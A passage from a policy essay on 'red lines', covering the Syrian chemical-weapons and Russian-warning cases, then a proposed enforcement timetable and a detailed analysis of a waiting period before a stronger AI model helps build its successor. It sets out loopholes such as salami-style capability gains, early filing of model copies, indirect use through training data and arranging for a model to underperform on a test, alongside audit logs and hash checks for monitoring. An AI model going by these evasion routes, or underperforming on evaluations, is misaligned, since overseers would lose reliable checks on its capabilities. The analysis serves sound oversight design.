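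The French analyst Bruno Tertrais, quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, asked how a trap could exist without a promise of nuclear retaliation. He also doubted that any president would decide to retaliate with nuclear weapons for the sake of reputation. Sagan maintained in *Responding to Chemical and Biological Threats*, a reply to critics, that the problem applies to threats stated "ambiguously or clearly."

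Ambiguity probably weakens the trap but doesn't remove it. Kennedy's warning of the "gravest issues" left him free to choose his response. But a leader has much less choice if listeners take a warning to mean one extreme response, however vague its wording. If a government hinted that it would sabotage a rival's data centers, its own public and allies might expect nothing less.

Domestic law leaves less room for unspecified consequences, because a company is entitled to know what penalties it faces. A legislature could follow the quarantine's example by specifying the first step in detail and setting only a maximum for the final penalty. Between states, the declarer could specify the same first step and say nothing about the last.

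### Syria

In August 2012, a reporter asked President Obama about Syria's chemical weapons, which Bashar al-Assad's government might use in the country's civil war. Obama said that "seeing a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" would be a red line for the United States and would change his calculus. *Red Lines for War* (2015) interprets the remark as an attempt to show that American resolve was genuine.

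Obama left the consequence open, but also left the demand unclear, because nobody could tell how many weapons counted as "a whole bunch." In June 2013 the White House concluded that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons on a small scale several times, killing an estimated 100 to 150 people. It promised more support for the rebels but did not strike.

On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a group of suburbs outside Damascus. The White House counted 1,429 dead, though other estimates were much lower. Obama prepared air strikes, but on 29 August the British Parliament voted against taking part. Two days later Obama announced that he had decided to strike but would first ask Congress for approval. It soon looked unlikely that Congress would approve.

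On 9 September a reporter asked Secretary of State John Kerry whether Assad could do anything to avoid an attack. Kerry replied that Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week, but added that Assad wasn't about to do it. Russia took up the idea the same day. By 14 September the United States and Russia had agreed on a plan, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The last of roughly 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals left the country in June 2014.

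The attacks continued, and Syrian forces began dropping chlorine in 2014. In April 2017 a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, and President Trump ordered 59 cruise missiles fired at a Syrian air base. A year later, after a chemical attack on Douma, the United States, Britain and France launched more strikes.

Many critics treat the episode as a plain failure of deterrence. Assad crossed the line repeatedly, the president announced a punishment and did not carry it out, and Assad stayed in power. Some American politicians also blamed the retreat for Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014, though research on reputation offers only uncertain support for that claim.

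Altman's argument suggests a more favorable reading. For about three weeks Assad and his Russian allies had to take the threat of an American attack seriously, and Washington dropped the attack in return for Syria giving up most of its chemical arsenal. Air strikes would probably have achieved less, because the planned strikes were limited and bombing chemical stores risks spreading their contents.

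Both readings are right about different parts of the case. Obama failed to deter the attack on Ghouta, then compelled Assad to give up something valuable. The settlement offered weaker protection against the next violation. The Security Council would have had to vote again to punish Syria, and Russia could veto that. Chlorine also has too many ordinary uses for anyone to remove it from a country, so Assad kept a crude chemical weapon after surrendering the better ones. Inspectors also long doubted that Syria had declared everything.

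### Russia's warnings over Ukraine

Russian officials have declared red lines over Western help for Ukraine far more often than they have enforced them. Georgia Tech's *Applying AI to Decipher Putin's Red Lines* describes how Adam Stulberg and Stephan De Spiegeleire used language models to search about 250,000 documents from 36 official Russian sources. They found 1,924 red-line statements and 357 nuclear threats.

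The red-line statements mostly followed Western actions instead of preceding them. Stulberg and De Spiegeleire describe a "self-defeating rhetoric cycle" in which a Western government sends aid, Russian officials warn that it has crossed a line, Western media amplify the warning, and Western governments send more aid. The nuclear threats were more closely related to Ukrainian attacks on Russian territory and seemed to carry more weight.

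If a government issues a hundred warnings and means five of them, a target that can't tell them apart will put the chance of enforcement at about one in twenty each time. It will underestimate the five real warnings, which is dangerous for both sides.

Western analysts disagree about the purpose of Russia's warnings. Some consider them bluffs, some think they signal real willingness to escalate, and others see calculated pressure for a compromise. Stulberg and De Spiegeleire object that all three views assume Russian leaders think about threats as Western theorists do. They suggest that Moscow is practicing "reflexive control," a Soviet idea that means shaping an opponent's perceptions so that it chooses what you want. The vagueness would then be deliberate, meant to make Western governments hesitate. However, the method seems self-defeating on their analysis.

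The evidence for that conclusion may miss cases in which warnings worked. A warning issued after one delivery of weapons may be meant to deter the next, so its timing doesn't prove that it was merely a reaction. The project also can't count the weapons that Western governments decided not to send. They debated tanks, fighter aircraft and long-range missiles for months before providing them, and NATO countries stayed out of the fighting, partly because they feared war with Russia.

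In September 2024 Putin warned that letting Ukraine fire Western long-range missiles deep into Russia would put NATO countries at war with Russia. Washington allowed it in November, and within days Russia fired a new type of ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, but it did not attack a NATO country. Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favors military restraint, argues against concluding from such episodes that Russia has no line it would enforce. That caution seems sound, because the West has tended to cross the lines it thought Russia was least likely to enforce.

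A regulator should reserve the term "red line" for the few acts it would respond to, and use a milder term for its other concerns.

### A response procedure for an AI line

Kennedy's advisers improvised their response, and Obama's settlement grew out of an answer at a press conference. A regulator of AI research should not count on improvising well, and could instead adopt a timetable in advance, such as the one below. The deadlines are judgments that nobody has tested on a laboratory.

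| Time after credible evidence of a crossing | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 day | The head of the regulator, acting alone | Declares a suspected crossing and orders a freeze |
| Within 2 days | The company | Saves and stops the run, stops using the new model for research, preserves its records and admits inspectors |
| By day 7 | A standing panel of technical experts | Reports whether the company crossed the line |
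| By day 10 | The head of the regulator | Publishes the finding, then lifts the freeze, seeks a penalty or offers a settlement |
| Day 14 | A judge | Extends the freeze, or it lapses |

One named official should make the first declaration, because a committee that needs consensus can take so long that the violator stops worrying. This gives one person a lot of power, but the automatic lapse limits it. Similarly, in American federal courts, a restraining order issued without notice to the other side generally expires within 14 days. The technical panel should not include anyone who decided to order the freeze, so that no member has to admit a mistake to clear the company.

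The interim demand to stop work comes before any argument about blame. The White House (1962) took this position on Cuba on 27 October 1962, stating that work on the missiles was continuing rapidly and that "no sensible negotiations" could proceed under that threat. A company under investigation likewise has a strong incentive to keep talking while its training run finishes.

A freeze is also cheap enough to use on imperfect evidence. If a run uses 100,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour each, a ten-day freeze would cost about $48 million, and the company could then resume from its saved copy. The regulator could compensate a company that the panel cleared, which would make false alarms less damaging and give the regulator a reason to be careful.

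The official should deliver the first order privately. Altman and Powers warn that public threats can provoke a target to resist, and Robert Kennedy's offer on Turkey depended on secrecy. But the secrecy should end with the finding on day 10. If it continued, other laboratories would not learn that the regulator acts on violations, and a company with friends in government might escape enforcement unnoticed.

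Sometimes full enforcement will be impossible, perhaps because the company runs services that hospitals or the armed forces rely on. The regulator could then suspend the penalty in return for terms that inspectors can check:

- The company hands the new model to a custodian and stops using it for research.
- Inspectors stay at the laboratory for a fixed period, with access to its records.
- The company gives up the time it gained, so that one that moved two months ahead by crossing the line waits two months before its next major run.
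- The full penalty takes effect without a new vote or hearing on the original violation if a judge finds that the company has broken the terms.

The waiting time leaves the company no further ahead than if it had complied, so the violation isn't rewarded. Restoring the penalty without a new vote is meant to avoid the weakness of the Syrian settlement.

In a dispute between governments, no single official could give the order, so the declaring government would send the same interim demand over a direct line and offer to freeze a comparable run of its own while inspectors visited both. MIRI's draft treaty gives an accused government five days to explain itself. Work should stop during those five days, because a project running at five times its old pace would otherwise make as much progress as it used to make in 25 days.

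Speed is the greatest difficulty with the procedure. Kennedy reached a settlement 12 days after he learned of the missiles, and the agreement on Syria came 24 days after the attack on Ghouta. A laboratory working at five times its old pace would make as much progress in those periods as it once made in 60 and 120 days. Anthropic paused the release of new advanced models 20 days after declaring that its threshold had been met.

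The violator's fear may also fade faster than in 1962. The Soviet missiles in Cuba were no more capable in the second week than in the first, although more of them were ready to fire. A laboratory whose new model is already improving the next one gains bargaining power every day, because a regulator that waits has more to lose by shutting the laboratory down and rivals have more to fear from it. A regulator that learns of a training run only after it has finished can no longer freeze it, so the order should cover use of the finished model from the first day.

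## A worked case: a waiting period before a stronger model builds the next

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed requiring AI companies to wait before using a much stronger new model to help build its successor. The proposal is a numerical red line on automated AI research, but nobody has yet turned it into a rule a regulator could enforce.

### What Amodei proposed

Amodei offered five principles for American legislation, which would bind only companies at or near the frontier:

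- Companies would assess a new frontier model's risks each time they began training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside groups they license, would test the models.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of employees.
- A waiting period would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement.
- Capability thresholds would block models whose safety and security had not kept up.

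As Lifland quotes it, the waiting period would apply to "a frontier AI model with significantly greater capabilities" and bar its use "to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models." It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. Amodei wants a line somewhere between routine help, such as code that filters training data, and an AI system that builds its successor without human intervention or understanding.

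The government could also block a release or an internal training run after a defined administrative process. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026), from Michael Parekh's newsletter, adds that Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. It may use the model for safety and security work from the first day. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Two weeks is short even for testing. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the European Union's code of practice, under which at least 20 business days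 (four weeks) is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. METR had about four weeks with GPT-5 before its release.

### Supporters and critics

Within hours, the heads of several rival companies backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown. Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented that month, and Parekh writes that Washington called the idea a hoax. Even for companies that agree AI should slow down, a 90-day wait is harder to agree to.

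In September Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had led to accusations of regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the industry they are supposed to restrain. A month earlier David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI," a reference to the offices that issue American driving licenses. Amodei told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow the frontier companies and favor smaller ones, often by exempting companies with low revenue or small training budgets. The waiting period partly fits this description, since companies below the frontier would not have to wait, but the leading company would keep its lead if all the frontier companies waited equally.

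*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Congress may become friendlier in January, when Democrats take control of both houses.

Others object that the wait is far too weak. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour, with Amodei proposing to slow to about 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström revised the slower speed to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, in which case six 14-day waits would total 84 days. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

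At the other extreme, wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that a pause would scare off investors and probably cause an "AI winter," after which progress might never recover. This is a weak argument against a waiting period, because a company could keep training and selling models throughout. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) also considers a pause a blunder but is more open to pacing. Leicht complains that nobody knows how pacing would work, and that policymakers will adopt a flawed version unless someone designs a better one first.

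### How much time a wait would buy

Lifland welcomes the waiting period but wants a longer one. Lifland's colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have built a model of how automated research might accelerate. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the latest version of that model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
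|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The first two columns of delays are Lifland's medians, which for the longer wait cover the whole range of 60 to 90 days. The last column is Gould and Bostock's. Both sets of figures come from the AI Futures Project's modeling, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland generously assumes that every small improvement to a model has to wait.

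Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is modest because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. In September, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities, and a 60-day wait alone would fall well short of that. Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run has an even smaller effect, which Lifland puts at two or three days.

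A limit on computing power might do more than a waiting period. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 percent of each company's computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate such caps as about as good as a wait or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. To enforce a wait, a regulator would only have to establish whether a company used a particular model before a particular date, whereas a cap requires someone to sort all of the company's computing into categories.

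### What counts as "much stronger"

The proposal doesn't specify how much more capable a model has to be to trigger the wait, or which earlier model to compare it with. Suppose the law sets the trigger at a gain of 10 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score described earlier, and a company's last cleared model, meaning the last one to complete a wait, scored 160. The company has found improvements worth 12 points. If it puts them all into one model, that model must wait. If it spreads them over three models, whether any of them must wait depends on which earlier model each is compared with.

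| Model | Score | Gain over the previous model | Gain over the last cleared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last cleared model | 160 | | |
| First new model | 164 | 4 | 4 |
| Second new model | 168 | 4 | 8 |
| Third new model | 172 | 4 | 12 |

If the rule compares each model with the previous one, no gain reaches 10 points, and the company could continue in steps of 4 indefinitely. These are salami tactics, though a company that releases often would do the same without intending to. The third model crosses the line if the rule compares it with the last cleared model instead. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) included this comparison in a draft rule nearly three weeks before Amodei's essay.

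The fix leaves a smaller gap. A company could file a copy of every new model and leave that copy unused during the wait while researchers used slightly weaker models. With a 60-day wait, the last cleared model would always be about 60 days old, and the company could use any model less than 10 points above it. The wait would then delay nothing until progress exceeded 10 points every 60 days, or 61 points a year. That is nearly four times the 15.5 points a year used earlier as one of Anthropic's baselines. A 5-point trigger with a 90-day wait would start to cause delays at about 20 points a year, slightly below Anthropic's recent pace of 22.

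A smaller trigger is harder to measure. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for Claude Fable 5 is 6.5 points wide, so a company could dispute almost any 5-point gain. A regulator could avoid the comparison by making researchers use only models above a minimum age. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests nine months. That rule is easier to check but applies equally to a breakthrough and a trivial update.

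### What counts as "helps build"

Anthropic's version depends on the purpose of the research, which is easy to disguise and sometimes ambiguous. An engineer might use the new model to study why an older one deceives its users, then use the findings to make the next model more capable overall. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, but they concede that this is hard to define crisply.

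The new model can also help indirectly. A company could have it write training examples for the old model, then use the improved old model to do the research. Much of the new model's ability would then contribute to building its successor, even though it never worked on the experiments itself. annawang's rule narrows these routes by forbidding all internal use except safety testing. That restricts the company more, because its lawyers and sales staff would also have to wait to use the model.

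Anthropic's promise also covers only its own conduct. If it released a model on the first day, a competitor could use it for research while Anthropic's staff waited. Delaying public release but not development or internal use would also offer little protection, as *Beware delaying public deployment* argues.

### When the clock starts

Anthropic's waiting period starts when training ends. But developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and an unfinished one may already be better than anything else the company has. Read literally, the promise doesn't stop researchers from using such a checkpoint before training ends. If the period started at the first checkpoint, a company could begin the wait with an early, weak version and finish it by the time the strong one was ready.

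annawang would start a separate clock for each checkpoint when the developer files its hash with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. It lets the auditor recognize the model later without receiving a copy. Training could continue during the wait, because a ban on training would encourage developers to save fewer checkpoints for testers. The drawback is that any change to the weights produces a new hash, so someone must decide whether a minor repair restarts the clock.

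Amodei's wording has at least three of the four weaknesses of red lines. It is imprecise about strength, incomplete about indirect help and arbitrary in its number of days. It may also be unverifiable, depending on what inspectors are allowed to see.

### The temptation to skip the wait

At five times the old pace of research, a company would make 15 months' worth of progress in 90 days. By waiting 90 days, it would lose all of that progress only if its research stopped completely. If it kept working with the old model, it would lose the difference between the progress it could make with the new model and the progress it made with the old one.

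| Speed with the previous model, as a multiple of the old pace | Progress during the 90 days, in months at the old pace | Progress given up, compared with five times the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (research stops) | 0 | 15 months |
| 1 | 3 | 12 months |
| 2 | 6 | 9 months |
| 4 | 12 | 3 months |

METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a fivefold speedup is still hypothetical. At twice the old pace, a company would give up at most six months by waiting, and probably much less. The temptation to skip the wait grows as each model becomes a better researcher than the last, which is also when the wait matters most.

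To deter a breach, the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it must exceed the gain. Suppose a month of progress at the old pace is worth 1 billion euros to a company, and waiting would lose it nine months of that progress. With a one-in-five chance of punishment, the penalty would have to exceed 45 billion euros. That is 30 times the maximum fine the Commission can impose under the EU's AI Act on a provider of general-purpose models with a turnover of 50 billion euros.

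A regulator could instead set the penalty in days, without having to guess what a month's lead is worth. A company that skipped a 90-day wait would be banned from using the new model for longer than the time it had gained. If the ban had a one-in-five chance of being imposed, it would have to last more than 450 days to deter the company. Few governments would do that to a leading laboratory, and the laboratory would know this. If inspectors and automatic rules raised the chance to nine in ten, a ban of just over 100 days would be enough, so better detection would help more here than harsher punishment.

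### Rivals who do not have to wait

An American law would bind American companies, so each would lose little to the others by waiting, but they could lose ground to foreign companies. Amodei thinks American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China's. If Chinese laboratories kept their pace, Gould and Bostock's 126-day delay would use up about two-thirds of a six-month lead, or a third of a twelve-month one.

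Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and computing power increasingly substitutes for researchers as AI improves. A waiting period fits this argument fairly well because it would leave American companies running slightly older models on far more chips than their Chinese competitors. But Parrack has to consider cases where the advantage shrinks, such as China pooling its chips while American companies keep theirs separate, or export controls failing.

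Lifland and colleagues add that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies learn from American models by copying their outputs or stealing the models themselves. A waiting period for internal research would slow China less than they hope, since a company could still sell its new model to the public on the first day.

These arguments make a wait of a few months look tolerable, but they don't support a wait of years, which Lifland thinks would probably require an agreement with China. The agency's power to lengthen the wait will therefore be hard to use without one, and companies will expect the agency to back down if a Chinese model takes the lead.

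### What inspectors would have to see

To confirm a wait, inspectors need to know when the new model was created and which models have worked on research since. Hashes filed with an auditor can establish the first, as long as the company files all of them. For the second, the full version of Dean and Larsen's (2026) proposal describes records that would work well. A company would log every job on its chips, recording the time, the user and any AI model that ran. Each log of internal AI use would link to any research jobs the model had launched, and each research job would link back to the AI agent that started it. An inspector could then search for a waiting model's hash and find every job it had run in or launched.

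Dean and Larsen accept that a determined cheater could defeat their basic method. They think auditors could use extra safeguards to limit the error to about 6 percent of computing power. That is acceptable for a cap on research computing but less so for a waiting period. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, 6 percent is 6,000 chips, which is more than enough for a forbidden model to plan the experiments that the other chips run.

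Cryptography may help inspectors with the narrower task of checking that the assistant answering researchers' questions really was the older model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system with which a company commits to a particular model and then proves that each answer came from it. The proofs don't cover answers that the company never submits, so inspectors would still have to account for the chips.

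Beijing would need much stronger evidence to believe that American companies were waiting. David (in Somerville) (2026) judges in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools for checking an international agreement are not ready. Until they are, countries that agreed to pause training would probably have to switch off their data centers and check on each other with inspectors and satellites.

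### An automatic response, and the first days after a breach

Using a model before its clearance date is a better trigger for an automatic penalty than a dispute about index points, because the model's hash either appears in the research logs or doesn't, while honest experts could disagree about a score. Blocking new models by default could also reduce the reliance on penalties. Anthropic already keeps its most sensitive models on restricted clusters. If a company's research systems accepted only models on a list signed by an auditor, a new model would stay locked out until the auditor added it, and nobody would have to decide to punish anyone. A company that bypassed the list would lose its permission to start large training runs on the day it did so.

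annawang would allow one exception. In an emergency, such as a harmful model already causing damage, the auditor could release a single named checkpoint to deal with it, and a public body would then confirm or revoke the decision.

After a breach, the response procedure set out earlier would begin with a freeze on the first day. The company would have to take the model off research and suspend every training run whose logs trace back to the model. By the second day, the company would give inspectors a list of the code, data and experiments the model had helped produce. The technical panel would then decide which of these the company must set aside.

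The company would also restart the 90-day wait, with extra time added. If it only had to make up the days it had skipped, it would lose nothing by trying to skip them.

### An illustrative redraft

The following rule is an illustration. Nobody has proposed this text, and the numbers are judgments.

> A frontier developer must file the hash of every new model, including unfinished versions, with a government auditor before using it for anything except safety testing. If the model scores at least 5 points above the developer's last cleared model on an index the agency names, then for 90 days after filing the developer may not use it internally except for safety testing, or supply it to anyone for AI research. A model trained on a waiting model's outputs must wait until that model is cleared. If the auditor finds in the logs that the developer put a model to a prohibited use before its wait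 ended, the developer loses permission to start large training runs until it has stopped the use, set aside the results and begun a new 120-day wait. The loss of permission lapses unless a judge confirms it within 14 days.

The agency would have to name the first "cleared" model itself, and set a minimum score below which nobody has to wait. Several weaknesses remain:

- Five points is still an arbitrary number, and it is smaller than the uncertainty in some scores. A developer could also arrange for a model to do badly on the test.
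- Filing copies early would still shorten the effective wait. At five times Anthropic's baseline, 5 points take about 24 days, so the 90-day wait would hold research back by about 66.
- Safety testing is a large exemption. Testers learn what a model does well, and may pass that on to the people building the next one.
- A company that sells a model can't reliably tell whether a customer is using it for AI research.
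- The extra 30 days deter only if inspectors catch and punish at least three breaches in four.
- Nobody can make researchers forget an idea that a waiting model gave them.
- Foreign developers remain free to ignore the rule, and pressure to suspend it would grow with each model they released.
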